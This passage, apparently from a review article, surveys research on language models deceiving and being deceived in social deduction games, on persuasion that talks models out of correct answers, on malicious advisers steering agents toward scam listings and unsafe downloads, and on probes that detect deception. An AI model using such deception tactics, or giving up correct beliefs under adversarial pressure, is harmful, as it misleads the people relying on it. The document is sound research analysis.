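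Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on Phi-4's internal activity while it answered under instructions to be honest or dishonest. Applied to the game, the probe told deceptive speech from honest speech almost perfectly, scoring 0.98 where 0.5 is chance. It may partly be detecting the impostor role, since deceptive speech and that role nearly coincide. Still, the speaker's internal activity contained a clear signal that was unavailable to the crewmates, who had only the words.

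### What the lies look like

Deceptive statements in social deduction games are seldom plainly false. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger collected the meeting talk from 1,100 games of Among Us in which Llama 3.2 (September 2024) played every role. They used Google's Gemini to classify the deceptive statements. It labeled 91.2% as equivocation (vague or noncommittal language that misleads), 2.2% as false statements and 0.7% as concealment, and could not classify the rest. On a sample of 50 statements, Gemini agreed with human coders 86% of the time, more often than the human coders agreed with each other.

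In a typical equivocation, an impostor says it was near Storage earlier but didn't really see what happened. An honest crewmate who saw nothing would say much the same. A detector that looked only for false statements would have caught only about one in 45 of these deceptions. Equivocation was more frequent in games with more ejections, which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to social pressure. Some of this link may instead arise because those games were longer and had more meetings.

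Speakers in WOLF also seldom invented things. Of the statements they marked as deceptive, about 10% were fabrications and 45% were omissions. The omission figure is far higher than the 0.7% for concealment in Among Us, probably because a speaker knows what it has left out, whereas an outside judge often can't tell that anything is missing. In both games, the listener has little to check against the record.

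Listeners might do better if they paid attention to how a deceiver talks. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tells of a Lying Machine*, looked for such cues in 5,404 public statements from 150 games of Chinese Werewolf. Twelve models played, including DeepSeek V3.2 (December 2025) and Kimi K2.5 (January 2026). They compared only ordinary wolves with ordinary villagers, because a comparison of the two full sides would mostly pick up the way Seers report their findings. They also adjusted for each statement's length and the model that produced it.

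Wolves used very slightly but reliably more words of both certainty and uncertainty than villagers did. In a random pairing of a wolf's statement with a villager's, the wolf's contains more certainty words only about 52% of the time, counting ties as half. The largest difference, 57% on the same measure, was in emotional emphasis, but it vanished when one word, *tai* ("too"), was removed from the word list. One wolf, for example, used the word to argue about evidence rather than to express emotion, calling two matching reports "too much of a coincidence".

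Human raters who didn't know the roles found more differences between wolves and villagers. On a scale from 0 to 3, they scored wolves about 0.4 higher than villagers for defending themselves at disproportionate length and 0.3 higher for presenting themselves as fair or reliable. Wolves were also less aggressive than villagers by the word counts, so a villager who watches for hostility would tend to suspect other villagers.

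Cui and colleagues then asked five language models to judge whether a single statement came from a wolf or a villager. Each judge first saw two labelled examples of each kind from the same speaker model. With equal numbers of wolf and villager statements, the judges were right between 60.8% and 70.2% of the time. That is better than the 54% that people average in lie-detection experiments, but the judges had labelled examples and were identifying roles rather than lies. Nobody checked whether the statements were true, and a true statement can still reveal that the speaker is a wolf.

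All these studies use only text. An impostor in Among Us can also mislead without speaking, by standing at a task it isn't doing, which a text version records only as a line in a log. *Lies We Can See* (2026) introduces a three-dimensional version built in Minecraft, where models see images, move around and talk in meetings. A crewmate has to notice what another player is doing before it can compare this with what the player says.

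### Are models harder to catch than people?

In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis used the same model to detect liars in Mafia games played by language models and in games played by people. GPT-4-Turbo (late 2023) read the transcripts and tried to identify the two mafiosi. In 35 of the games all the players were copies of GPT-4o (May 2024), and in 28 they were people recruited online. GPT-4-Turbo read each game up to the end of the first day, then up to the end of the second, and so on.

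It found at least one mafioso in 52.3% of the transcripts from model games and 58.6% of those from human games, compared with 37.8% and 40.3% by guessing. It found both mafiosi in 8.1% and 12.6%, compared with about 2% or 3% by guessing. Kao, Vats and Davis conclude that the models deceive better than people do.

The evidence for that is weak. The averages come from 111 and 87 transcripts, many of which are longer or shorter versions of the same game. The 6-point difference is smaller than its standard error, which is about 7 points even if we treat every transcript as independent. The result reversed on the fourth day, though only 17 games lasted that long.

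The transcripts also differ in much more than the skill of the liars. Messages averaged 110 words in the model games and 6 in the human ones, so a full model game ran to nearly 30,000 words and a human game to about 430. Kao, Vats and Davis argue that the length did not simply overwhelm the detector, because it did better as it read more days. But later days also bring more votes and deaths, which could help even a detector that was struggling with the length. GPT-4o's innocent players may also have made the liars harder to find by sounding suspicious themselves, even if the liars were not especially good at lying. In one game the detector accused a bystander partly for subtly suggesting that others were steering the conversation, which it treated as a common mafia tactic.

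### Does remembering earlier games help?

In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, Ellawela (2026) gave GPT-5.1 (November 2025) the chance to learn other players' habits over 188 games of Avalon. After each game, the program revealed all the roles, and each player wrote notes on its own play and everyone else's. It could read these notes in later games.

Reputations formed quickly in a run of 50 games with the same five players. In their notes, the players called Bob "straightforward" 27 times when he had been good and never when he had been evil. They wrote the notes after learning his role, so the difference may reflect only hindsight. The reputations still affected play, and in the last 30 games the two players with the best reputations joined approved teams 46% more often than the two with the worst.

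This may not have helped the good side. The program dealt new roles at random for each game, so a player's honesty in one game was no evidence of honesty in the next. Memory could help only if players had noticed how someone's manner changed between good and evil roles. A few players saw the danger, including Bob, who warned in the 35th game that relying on past games "can be a trap" if a trusted player had now drawn an evil role.

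Ellawela compared games with and without memory in groups of five to ten players, but didn't measure whom the players suspected. The evil side won 40 of 60 games when players had memory and 48 of 60 when they didn't. This difference could easily be due to chance. With only ten games per group size, the effect of memory ranged from 40 percentage points in favour of the good side to 10 points against it. The evil players also had memory, so even a real effect might not come from better detection.

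Deceivers hid their role better when they had more time to reason. When Ellawela ran GPT-5.1 at medium or high reasoning effort, evil players passed early missions to earn trust before sabotaging later ones in 9 of 12 games. At low effort, they did so in 27 of 76 comparable games, and in none of the 6 low-effort games from the same experiment. A good player who trusts teammates because their first mission succeeded will be wrong more often against such opponents.

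## Whether models can be argued out of correct beliefs

In most of the detection tests, a model read a transcript and nobody tried to change its answer. In a game, players who know the correct answer have a strong incentive to argue against it, so a villager might suspect the right player in the morning and vote for someone else after the discussion.

### Measuring a lost belief

To catch this, researchers need to know what the model believed before the discussion as well as what it believed or did afterwards. The *belief-change rate* is the share of correct beliefs that the model gives up:

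belief-change rate = (cases right before and wrong after) / (cases right before).

Final vote totals can hide such changes. Suppose that before the discussion, 40 of 100 villagers suspect a Werewolf and 60 suspect an innocent player. Liars then talk 10 of the 40 out of their correct suspicion, while honest players persuade 10 of the 60 to suspect a Werewolf instead. As a result, 40 villagers vote for a Werewolf, the same number as without discussion, but the belief-change rate is 10 in 40, or 25%.

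The rate excludes villagers who were wrong from the start, since they had no correct belief to lose. Dividing by all 100 villagers would give 10%, and a village with fewer correct beliefs at the start would appear more resistant to persuasion. Researchers also need a comparison in which nobody argues, because language models sometimes answer the same question differently from one run to the next.

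Win rates are even weaker evidence than votes of whether a model was argued out of a correct belief. He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models*, used a questionnaire to place models on a scale from persuasive to compliant and then had them play Werewolf in random roles. The more compliant models won 54–57% of their games, compared with 40–51% for the moderately persuasive ones, and identified roles more accurately. But without a measure of beliefs before the discussion, we can't tell whether a compliant villager suspected the right player all along or was talked out of a wrong suspicion by an honest Seer.

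*Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it is to tell from a win why a side won. A program estimated every player's role and passed the estimates to the players. Across 200 paired games, this raised the good side's win rate from 20.5% to 39%. Yet the players' actions agreed with the estimates only about 21% of the time, and giving the estimates only to the werewolves helped the good side more than giving them only to the good side. Gao and colleagues leave the cause open. Because the estimates came from the program, the low agreement doesn't show that the models ignored their own beliefs.

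Another approach is to compare games with and without discussion. *Communication Shapes Collective Inference in Self-Adapting LLM Societies* (2026) does this for Mafia, and measures how far the village's eliminations depart from blind chance. If *m* of the *n* living players are mafia, a blind elimination hits one with probability m/n. The actual probability *q* is then

logit(q) = logit(m/n) + θ,

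where logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), and θ is positive if the village does better than chance. With two mafiosi among seven players, a θ of 0.5 would raise the probability of a hit from 29% to 40%. If θ were lower with discussion than without it, talking would be hurting the village. The comparison still wouldn't show which players had changed their minds.

### What an accusation does to a listener

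Yang and colleagues provide the most detailed before-and-after readings from a social deduction game. They collected 1,224 messages in which one player cast suspicion on another, drawn from 200 seven-player games of Werewolf. Each tested model took the place of a surviving village player and saw only what that player would have seen. The shifts in suspicion it reported range from −3 to +3, with positive numbers meaning an increase.

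Yang and colleagues tested 40 configurations of open models and, in a smaller experiment, six commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The table gives the average shift in suspicion of the *accused* player, split by whether the model already trusted the accuser.

| Models | Accuser's real side | Accuser trusted | Neutral | Accuser distrusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 open | Village | +0.94 | +0.71 | +0.33 |
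| 40 open | Wolf | +0.96 | +0.53 | +0.14 |
| 6 commercial | Village | +0.63 | +0.35 | −0.46 |
| 6 commercial | Wolf | +0.81 | +0.05 | −0.62 |

A wolf the model trusted was as convincing as a trusted villager. This held even when the accused was innocent, so wolves truthfully accusing their partners don't explain the result. Yang and colleagues conclude that models accept an accusation once they trust its source, without considering that the source may be lying.

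But a model that mistakes a wolf for a villager has little reason to treat the wolf's accusation differently from a villager's. Its error came earlier, when it decided to trust the wolf, so the trusted-wolf result is better evidence of weak detection than of misplaced trust.

On average, when a wolf accused another player, the open models became slightly more suspicious of the accused, even if they already thought the accuser was probably a wolf. The accusation also made them a little less suspicious of the accuser. If wolves seldom accuse their partners, an accusation from a likely wolf should make the accused look *more* innocent. The commercial models responded that way, lowering their suspicion of the accused by 0.62 and raising their suspicion of the wolf by 0.87.

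None of these figures measures how often models changed their beliefs. A one-point shift could turn a correct belief into a wrong one, or only move a player from "surely a villager" to "probably a villager". The models cast no votes. Yang and colleagues also showed each model its own earlier rating, which may have anchored its answer.

### The Sheriff's influence

Some groups play Werewolf with a Sheriff, an elected player who speaks last, sums up the discussion and recommends a vote. Du and Zhang (2024), in *Helmsman of the Masses?*, measured how many players the Sheriff persuaded. Each player cast a trial vote just before the Sheriff spoke and a real vote afterwards, and Du and Zhang counted those who switched to the Sheriff's choice.

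Eight models were each assigned the role of Sheriff for 30 games, without an election, so that every model got a turn. All the other players were GLM-3, which is now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. Between 4% and 15% of players switched to the Sheriff's choice. With at most six other players, that is less than one switch per vote on average.

More trust did not bring more influence. Mistral 7B changed the most votes of any Sheriff, although players trusted it the least relative to how much they trusted one another. Du and Zhang did not measure how often players switched when they voted twice and heard nothing in between, so some of the switches may have had nothing to do with the Sheriff's speech.

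The count also includes switches from a wrong suspect to a right one. Its denominator includes players who already agreed with the Sheriff and so could not switch, which makes the other players look harder to persuade than they were. Sheriffs who were secretly Werewolves had little influence, so these games offer little evidence that a hostile leader could argue villagers out of correct beliefs.

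Du and Zhang also had eight students play five games each alongside GLM-3. The students switched to the Sheriff's choice 8% of the time, compared with 13% for the models, even though they trusted the Sheriff more relative to other players. The sample is small, but it hints that people can trust a speaker and still keep their own vote.

The newer set-up in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) also has a Sheriff, whose vote counts as one and a half votes. Every player rates all the others for reliability before each day's discussion. A researcher could compare those ratings with the day's votes to calculate how often villagers abandon a correct suspicion.

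### Following a malicious adviser

The largest recent losses come from outside these games. In the October 2026 version of their study, Robinson and colleagues gave six models three kinds of task. In Web Navigation, a model follows links to find a safe download of a video game demo while avoiding pages with viruses. In Online Commerce, it picks the best of four listings, one of which is a scam. In Code Merging, it chooses which of four proposed changes will fix a security flaw without creating another. The websites and listings were real, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the code around real vulnerabilities.

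Each model first did the tasks alone, then with an adviser played by GPT-5, which knew the right answer and wrote a sentence or two of argument at each step. A helpful adviser argued for the best choice, and a malicious one argued against it or for a bad one. The model was told only that the advice was what "another player thinks you should do". In one example, a classic convertible was priced at about half as much as its rivals. The malicious adviser recommended it as a bargain, while the helpful adviser treated the low price as a reason for caution.

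The table shows the six models' average success rate and their ratings, from −1 to 1, of the action each adviser wanted.

| Task | Instances | Alone | Malicious adviser | Helpful adviser | Rating of harmful action | Rating of helpful action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web Navigation | 4 | 79.2% | 29.2% | 83.3% | −0.62 | +0.05 |
| Online Commerce | 10 | 67.8% | 21.7% | 91.7% | −0.48 | +0.65 |
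| Code Merging | 10 | 66.7% | 40.8% | 98.3% | −0.32 | +0.92 |
| Average | | 71.2% | 30.6% | 91.1% | −0.47 | +0.54 |

Malicious advice lowered the models' average success rate by 40.6 percentage points, from 71.2% alone to 30.6%. Robinson and colleagues don't report how often a model went from right to wrong on the same instance, but these averages imply that the models lost at least 57% of their successes (40.6 of every 71.2). They lost more than that if the malicious adviser accidentally helped them solve any instances they had got wrong alone. In Online Commerce, the models under attack scored slightly below the 25% expected from choosing at random.

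All six models were vulnerable. DeepSeek V4 Flash lost the most, at 48 points, and Gemini 3.6 Flash the least, at 28. GPT-5.6 Terra fell from 69% to 23%, and Claude Opus 4.8 from 72% to 30%. Claude lost only 10 points in Code Merging but fell from 75% to zero in Web Navigation, which had only four instances.

Skill at a task did not clearly protect a model. Across the 18 combinations of model and task, the correlation between success alone and success under attack was 0.28, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.25). Robinson and colleagues describe skill and vigilance as largely separate. But with only 18 data points, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7. The six models also had very similar average scores working alone, between 67% and 74%, so the experiment could show little about the effect of a large difference in skill.

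### Judging the advice and acting on it

Robinson and colleagues base their claim of misplaced trust on these ratings. Every model rated the harmful actions below zero on average and the helpful ones above zero, yet the same models often did what the malicious adviser wanted.

The ratings rule out a general inability to tell good actions from bad ones, but they don't establish that the models misplaced their trust in the adviser. The models rated and chose actions under different conditions. When choosing, a model had to reply with only a letter or number. The rating question asked whether a single action would serve the goal, which may have prompted scrutiny that the model would not otherwise have applied. In that case, the model failed to check the advice when choosing, and may not have particularly trusted the adviser.

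A more serious objection is that the model may not have seen the adviser's argument when it gave its rating. The rating prompt in the appendix contains only the proposed action, such as which page to open next, so the rating records what the model thinks of the action without the argument. The argument may then have convinced the model that the harmful action was a good one by the time it chose, in which case it lost a correct belief rather than misplacing its trust in the adviser.

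The averages also don't show individual cases. A model with a mean rating of −0.47 could have recognised most of the bad advice as bad and followed mainly the advice it had rated highly. Claude Opus 4.8's mean rating for harmful actions was only −0.17, so it probably rated some of them favourably. Researchers could settle this by asking for the rating straight after the argument, in the same conversation, and comparing it with the model's choice in each instance.

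Still, poor judgement alone can't easily explain the results by task. Of the three main tasks, the models rated harmful actions most negatively in Web Navigation, where they lost 50 points, and least negatively in Code Merging, where they lost 26. Robinson and colleagues also tested Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Ratings of harmful advice were less negative there than in any of the main tasks, but the average loss was 20 points, and Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.8-27B lost nothing. If recognising harm were enough to prevent it, the models should have lost least in the tasks where their ratings were most negative. Four tasks are too few to prove much, and the Sokoban adviser was told not to name exact moves, which made its advice harder to follow.

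On balance, misplaced trust remains a good explanation of some of these failures. A reminder that the adviser might be manipulative restored part of the lost performance, which gives this explanation some support. A similar gap between stated belief and action can occur in a game. In one transcript from Mini-Mafia, a small version of Mafia, a villager says it believes the detective and then votes against the detective.

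### Repeated persuasion

Experiments with factual questions measure lost beliefs more directly, because researchers can repeat the same question after every argument. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) introduces one such test, DuET-PD. It uses multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers professional and academic knowledge, and SALAD-Bench, which covers safety.

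If a model answered correctly, a simulated user argued for a plausible wrong answer for three turns. After each turn, the program asked the original question again and kept that exchange out of the conversation so that the model's reply would not influence it later. The user either only asserted the wrong answer or added one of six kinds of appeal, such as evidence, expert opinion or emotion.

The nine models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores describe older models. On the knowledge questions, they gave up 79% of their correct answers on average, ranging from 51% for GPT-4o to 97% for Llama 3.1 8B. On the safety questions, the average was 52%, and GPT-4o gave up only 12%. Most of the losses happened in the first turn.

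GPT-4o's accuracy on the knowledge questions fell from 55.85% before the arguments to 27.32% after them, so it kept about 49% of its correct answers (27.32/55.85). Tan and colleagues write that it kept its correct answer in only 27% of cases, but that figure is its accuracy over all the questions, including those it got wrong before anyone argued.

The seven open models changed 76% of their correct answers across the two sets of questions when the user only repeated the wrong answer, and none of the six appeals changed more. This looks much more like deference to the user than persuasion. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini changed 32% of their correct answers after simple repetition and 41% after claims of evidence, so the content of an argument made some difference to them.

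### Confidence before the change

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, studied in more detail how models abandon their beliefs. They tested six models from 2024, including GPT-4o-mini and versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, on yes-or-no questions about general facts, medicine and hateful speech. A simulated speaker argued for the wrong answer for up to four turns, and after each turn the researchers used a separate question to check whether the model had changed its answer.

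In one version of the experiment, the models also rated their confidence from 0 to 5. When a model eventually changed its answer, its confidence started at 4.2 on average and fell from turn to turn until the change. When a model kept its answer, its confidence stayed high throughout. A drop in stated confidence could therefore warn an observer that a model is about to change its answer, unless the change comes too early for any warning. Llama 3.2 3B, for example, made 82.5% of its changes on the first turn.

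Huang and colleagues also tested whether asking models for their confidence would make them more resistant to persuasion, as reflecting on one's own attitude can do in people. Asking made the model less robust in 12 of 18 combinations of model and dataset. GPT-4o-mini's robustness fell by about 19 points on average, but robustness mostly rose for Llama 3.2 3B and for Mistral 7B on the factual and medical questions.

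Huang and colleagues suggest that stating a confidence score may expose doubts that would otherwise have no effect, or that the extra task may make it harder for the model to keep its answer. Their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

The robustness score also complicates the comparison, because a model that starts with fewer correct answers has fewer to abandon and can score higher. The score is 100% minus the share of all questions on which the model went from right to wrong. Suppose a model answers 60% of the questions correctly at first, then switches to a wrong answer on half of those. Its robustness is 70%, although its belief-change rate is 50%. If asking the small models for their confidence made them answer fewer questions correctly at the start, their robustness could have improved without any change in how well they resisted persuasion.

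### Pressure from a majority

In a social deduction game, a villager often faces several players who agree with one another. The psychologist Solomon Asch studied this situation in the 1950s by having actors give the same wrong answer about the length of a line. Many participants went along with them at least some of the time. Several groups have run similar experiments with language models.

*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) tested 23 models on questions they had already answered correctly, so its results measure how often models changed a correct belief. Models abandoned more correct answers with each increase in the number of peers asserting the same wrong answer. When all the peers agreed, 84% of the abandoned answers on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changed to the option the peers had named, as did 89% on GPQA,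 a set of difficult science questions. Both tests normally offer three wrong options, so a model that switched only because it had become unsure would have chosen the peers' option about a third of the time.

A single peer who gave the right answer reduced conformity by 7.5 points on MMLU and by 16 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The benefit came from what the dissenter said, not from breaking the group's unanimity. This matters for Werewolf, where a lone Seer with a true report may be the only player contradicting a mistaken village.

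How much one ally helps depends on the model's size. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models faced seven peers. With all seven against them, small models conformed in 27.8% of cases, medium-sized ones in 10.4%, and large ones (at least 27 billion parameters) in 7.1%. The large models conformed less with every additional ally, down to 0.2% with five. The small and medium models behaved roughly as if they were following the majority. They barely improved with one or two allies, and gave up the wrong answer only as its supporters were becoming the minority.

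In Werewolf, the number of players who accuse someone can be useful evidence, because most players are honest. But honest players copy one another, so four people who accuse the same player may all be relying on a single remark by a Werewolf. A villager who treats their accusations as four independent pieces of evidence will be far too confident that the accused player is a Werewolf.

A wrong answer also has to be plausible to sway a model. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that every frontier model it tested conformed, strongly when the peers' answer was close to the model's own and negligibly when it was far away. Ten peers were often no more effective than five, so the pressure may level off after the first few. The paper also points out that a group could exploit a model's openness to nearby answers by moving it through a series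 of small, plausible steps. In a game, deceivers might find it easier to shift a villager's vote to the player it suspects second most than to one it has never suspected.

Following the majority can also correct a mistake. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) separates cases where the majority's answer was better than the model's own from cases where it was worse. Models moved their answers towards their peers' answers more than people did. In groups of models, a single switch to a worse majority answer could cancel the benefit of the discussion.

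A model that gives in to a majority may still hold its original belief. *Silent Dissent* (2026) looked for traces of that belief in the internal activity of models that had given in. The four models gave in at rates ranging from 8% for Qwen3.5-4B to 90% for a Llama model. When Qwen3.6-27B gave in, the trace of the original premise was a little under half as strong as when its peers had agreed with it. In the Llama model, the trace almost vanished. The questions differed between conditions, and *Silent Dissent* treats these comparisons only as an observation. In both models, merely mentioning a rival premise weakened the trace about as much as giving in did, so a weaker trace doesn't prove that the majority changed the model's belief.

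## Whether resistance has grown with general ability

In July 2024, Bailis and colleagues ran six Gemini and GPT models through their Werewolf Arena. The overall winner, Gemini 1.5 Pro, did especially well as a villager. Models have become far more capable since then. If resistance to manipulation depends on reasoning, they should also have become harder to fool, and tournaments between older and newer models are the natural way to test this.

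### Patel's Clocktower tournament

The largest recent jump is in results Patel published in November 2026 from his Blood on the Clocktower benchmark, which ranked models using 386 games. In the game, the good players try to execute the Demon, who leads the evil team and kills someone each night. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is rated about 430 Elo points above Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, so Astra should win about 92% of their games.

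Part of that gap could come from better lying. A 100-point lead predicts a win rate of 64%, which a model could reach by winning 78% of its games as evil and only 50% as good. Better lying can explain less of a 430-point lead. If Astra plays each role equally often and wins 92% overall, it must win at least 84% in each role, even if it wins every game in the other. Good teams win about 60% of games on the separate Clocktower Radio leaderboard. If Patel's version has a similar balance, Astra's good team beats Opus 4.6's liars much more often than an evenly matched team would. If the true gap were only 300 points, the minimum would still be 70%.

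That 92% is a prediction, though. With 386 games spread over all the pairings, any two models met only a few times.

*El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar* (Blanco, 2026), a Spanish summary of the benchmark, reports that OpenAI's advantage over Anthropic comes from the good role, where its models are more sceptical of an isolated piece of evidence. The two companies' models perform about equally well in the evil role. This comparison between companies doesn't show how much either one's models improved over the year. But the benchmark's site has replays of 538 games with every player's reasoning, so researchers could count how often good players dropped a correct suspicion.

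Winning as the good team also takes more than resistance, because the team has to pool its information and agree on an execution. When each team is made up of a single model, players may also recognize the other team by its style. In 2024, Bailis and colleagues noticed that Gemini and GPT-4 players both seemed able to do this. GPT-4 was wordier, and Gemini villagers found that suspicious. Foaster describes a game in which two werewolves run by GPT-OSS gave nearly identical speeches, and a villager said they were reading from the same script. A newer model could therefore win more often as good by noticing which players don't sound like itself. Mixing several models on each team would remove most of that clue.

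### Win rates by role

Clocktower Radio publishes separate win rates for the good and evil teams. Its models play mirrored games, in which the roles stay the same and the two models swap teams. In a May 2026 snapshot with 27 entries, the nine highest-rated models won an average of 75% of their games as good and 54% as evil. The nine lowest-rated won 37% and 27%. The gap between the two groups was wider when they played as good.

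Golechha and Garriga-Alonso found the opposite in Among Us, where newer models improved only at lying. Part of the difference may come from how the games were set up. A single crewmate had limited influence on their games, whereas on Clocktower Radio one model makes every decision for the good team, so its skill or gullibility affects the result much more.

Some models appear on the leaderboard twice, with different amounts of reasoning before each move. Comparing a model's two entries holds most other factors constant.

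| Model and reasoning setting | Good, less reasoning | Good, more reasoning | Evil, less reasoning | Evil, more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (low, medium) | 72% | 76% | 47% | 60% |
| GPT-5 mini (low, medium) | 22% | 52% | 22% | 33% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (off, on) | 54% | 67% | 28% | 37% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (low, medium) | 58% | 60% | 33% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (low, medium) | 48% | 39% | 34% | 30% |

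More reasoning raised the average win rate by about 8 points in each role, so it helped the liars about as much as their targets. On the good side, only GPT-5 mini's improvement is clearly too large to be luck, and Flash-Lite's drop could easily be chance. An earlier snapshot lists between 29 and 96 matches for each of these entries, and each match includes only one game on the good side. The Decoder reported similarly mixed results from Foaster's Werewolf tournament, where OpenAI's o3 adapted well to new information while the smaller o4-mini, also a reasoning model, stayed rigid.

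Successive versions from the same company offer another rough comparison. The win rate as good rose from 13% for DeepSeek V3.2 to 67% for V4 Pro. It also rose by 6 points from Kimi K2.5 to K2.6 and by 7 points from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, both at low reasoning, but fell by 12 points from Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning on, to Grok 4.3. All four companies' newer models did better as evil. General progress has usually brought better play against liars, but the Grok upgrade seems to have made the model easier for liars to beat and slightly better at lying.

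The two Clocktower benchmarks don't always agree on which model is stronger. Blanco puts GPT-5.4 behind Astra by 580 points, which implies that it trails Opus 4.6 by about 150. On Clocktower Radio, GPT-5.4 leads Opus 4.6 by 64 points, even at low reasoning. Clocktower Radio's margins of error are too small to explain the whole discrepancy. Its prompts may matter more, since they require every model to consider several possibilities for who is evil before it acts. The site reports that this significantly improved play for all models. A model that is easy to fool under one set of instructions may do much better under another.

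These results conflict slightly with two other findings. Robinson and colleagues found a weak link between skill at a task and resistance to bad advice, and in Mini-Mafia some small models are better at detection than larger ones. However, the six models Robinson and colleagues tested were nearly equal in skill, whereas the ratings on Clocktower Radio span more than 500 points. A relationship that is obvious over that range could go undetected among such similar models.

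### Game Arena's Werewolf leaderboard

Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data science competitions, added Werewolf to their Game Arena platform in February 2026. According to Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, every model on the platform plays every other many times, and the code that connects the models to the games is public. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the first two places on the Werewolf leaderboard of 22 January 2026. They also led the platform's chess leaderboard. This fits the idea that general ability carries over to Werewolf, but the sample is only two models, both from the company behind the platform.

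For safety, Google uses Werewolf to test both whether models detect manipulation and how well they can deceive others when they play a werewolf. The leaderboard combines the two in one "Equilibrium Rating", so a model could climb it just by becoming a better liar. To serve the safety purpose, Google would need to publish separate scores for the two roles. Kaggle's *Evaluating LLMs by finding werewolves* (2026) puts more weight on communication and teamwork for businesses that use several AI agents, and a combined score is less of a problem for that purpose.

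### The minion who asked to be accused

Ratings also provide little information about how strong models fool each other. In Patel's game where the evil leader accuses an accomplice, Astra played evil against Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model than Opus 4.6. Astra's Demon, Harper, claimed to be the Investigator, a good character who learns which players may be evil. One of Harper's minions, Alex, was the Baron, whose power didn't require him to stay alive. Alex privately suggested that Harper accuse him. He called himself "expendable" and foresaw that an Undertaker, a good character who learns an executed player's identity, would confirm the accusation.

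Harper accused Alex, and the good team executed him. The real Undertaker then announced, truthfully, that Alex had been the Baron. Harper became the most trusted player in the game and kept killing good players at night until evil won.

The good players had checked Harper's story in the way one would want them to. They compared it with independent evidence from an honest source, and it passed. Suppose they had started with a 1 in 4 chance that Harper was evil. An honest Investigator would nearly always point to a real minion. If an evil player would do so with probability *s*, then after the Undertaker's report the chance that Harper is evil is

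(1/4 × s) / (1/4 × s + 3/4).

If evil players almost never betray a teammate, say one time in 20, the chance that Harper is evil falls to 1.6%, and the good team can reasonably stop worrying about Harper. If they do it half the time, the chance is 14%. If they always do it, the report gives no evidence about Harper, and the chance stays at 25%. Even with perfect arithmetic, the good team would have gone wrong if it underestimated *s*.

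Model players betray each other fairly readily. Foaster's profiles describe a version of Kimi K2 that regularly sacrificed its partner for credibility. A Qwen3 werewolf led the case against its partner as soon as the partner slipped up, and a Gemini 2.5 Flash werewolf voted against its partner when the partner was going to lose the vote anyway. Alex went further by proposing his own execution in advance. Still, a good team that knew this record would not have treated a minion's death as near-proof of the accuser's honesty.

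Better detection of false statements would have helped only if it caught the one false claim, that Harper was the Investigator. Everything that anyone could check was true. Harper's survival may have been a better clue. A Demon usually wants trusted opponents dead, so the town might have wondered a little more each morning why Harper was still alive.

### The trap for the Saint

In another game, Opus 5.5 was evil and Opus 4.6 was good. One good player was the Saint, whose execution immediately loses the game for the good team. The Saint had led the town to correctly identify the Demon. But one of the minions would become the new Demon if the old one died, and noted privately that the town would have no way to know it had happened.

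She therefore joined the attack on her own leader, truthfully accusing him. But she added that if the game continued after his execution, the town should execute the Saint the next day, because the Saint would then look like an evil player who had pushed the town into killing an innocent. The Saint called this a fair deal, and the Demon used his last words to urge the town to honor it.

Killing the Demon normally ends the game, but not always, so the bargain is weaker than it sounds. Clocktower Radio's counts give a rough idea of how often the game continues. Good teams won 931 games, 15 of them through the Mayor, a character who can win without the Demon's death. The other 916 ended with the Demon's death. In 137 other cases, a minion took over after the Demon died, so a dead Demon left a successor of this kind about 13% of the time (137 of 1,053).

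Now suppose the town is 90% sure that it has the Demon. The chance that the game continues after the execution is 0.9 × 0.13 + 0.1, or about 22%. If it does continue, the chance that the dead player really was the Demon is

(0.9 × 0.13) / (0.9 × 0.13 + 0.1) = 0.117 / 0.217,

or about 54%. The town should still think it more likely than not that it had killed the Demon and that the Saint had been right all along. By accepting the deal, the Saint took on roughly a one in five chance that the town would turn on an honest player and lose everything at a stroke.

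The good players here were more to blame than the ones who trusted Harper. They had detected the real Demon, but they overlooked a possibility that the rules allow, and the minion did not need a false statement to mislead them. A model that reasoned further ahead could have seen that possibility, which gives the reasoning explanation some support.

Patel chose these games because the plays impressed him, so they aren't evidence of how common such tricks are. He also thinks current models are limited in how well they plan and reason over a long game. Still, Opus 5.5 deceives in one game and is deceived in the other, so a model can exploit its predecessor and still be fooled by a stronger rival. Agarwal and colleagues would expect this if lying improves faster than detection.

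### Werewolves that vote for the Jester

Mittal's Triadic Werewolf provides the clearest evidence that a model that seems capable can fail at this sort of reasoning. In this game, a Jester wins by getting the village to vote it out. Each game had six Villagers, a Doctor, two Werewolves and the Jester, with no Seer. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B played 20 games each, with the same model playing every role in a game. The Jester won 55% of the games, the village 37% and the Werewolves 8%.

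GPT-4.1's Werewolves voted for the Jester on the first day in 60–70% of games, even though they lost if the Jester was voted out. The rate was 30–40% for Llama and 20–30% for DeepSeek. The prompts had warned the Werewolves that a suspicious player might be the Jester. GPT-4.1's villagers won all 11 games without a Jester and 35% of comparable games with one, so the model could play ordinary Werewolf well enough.

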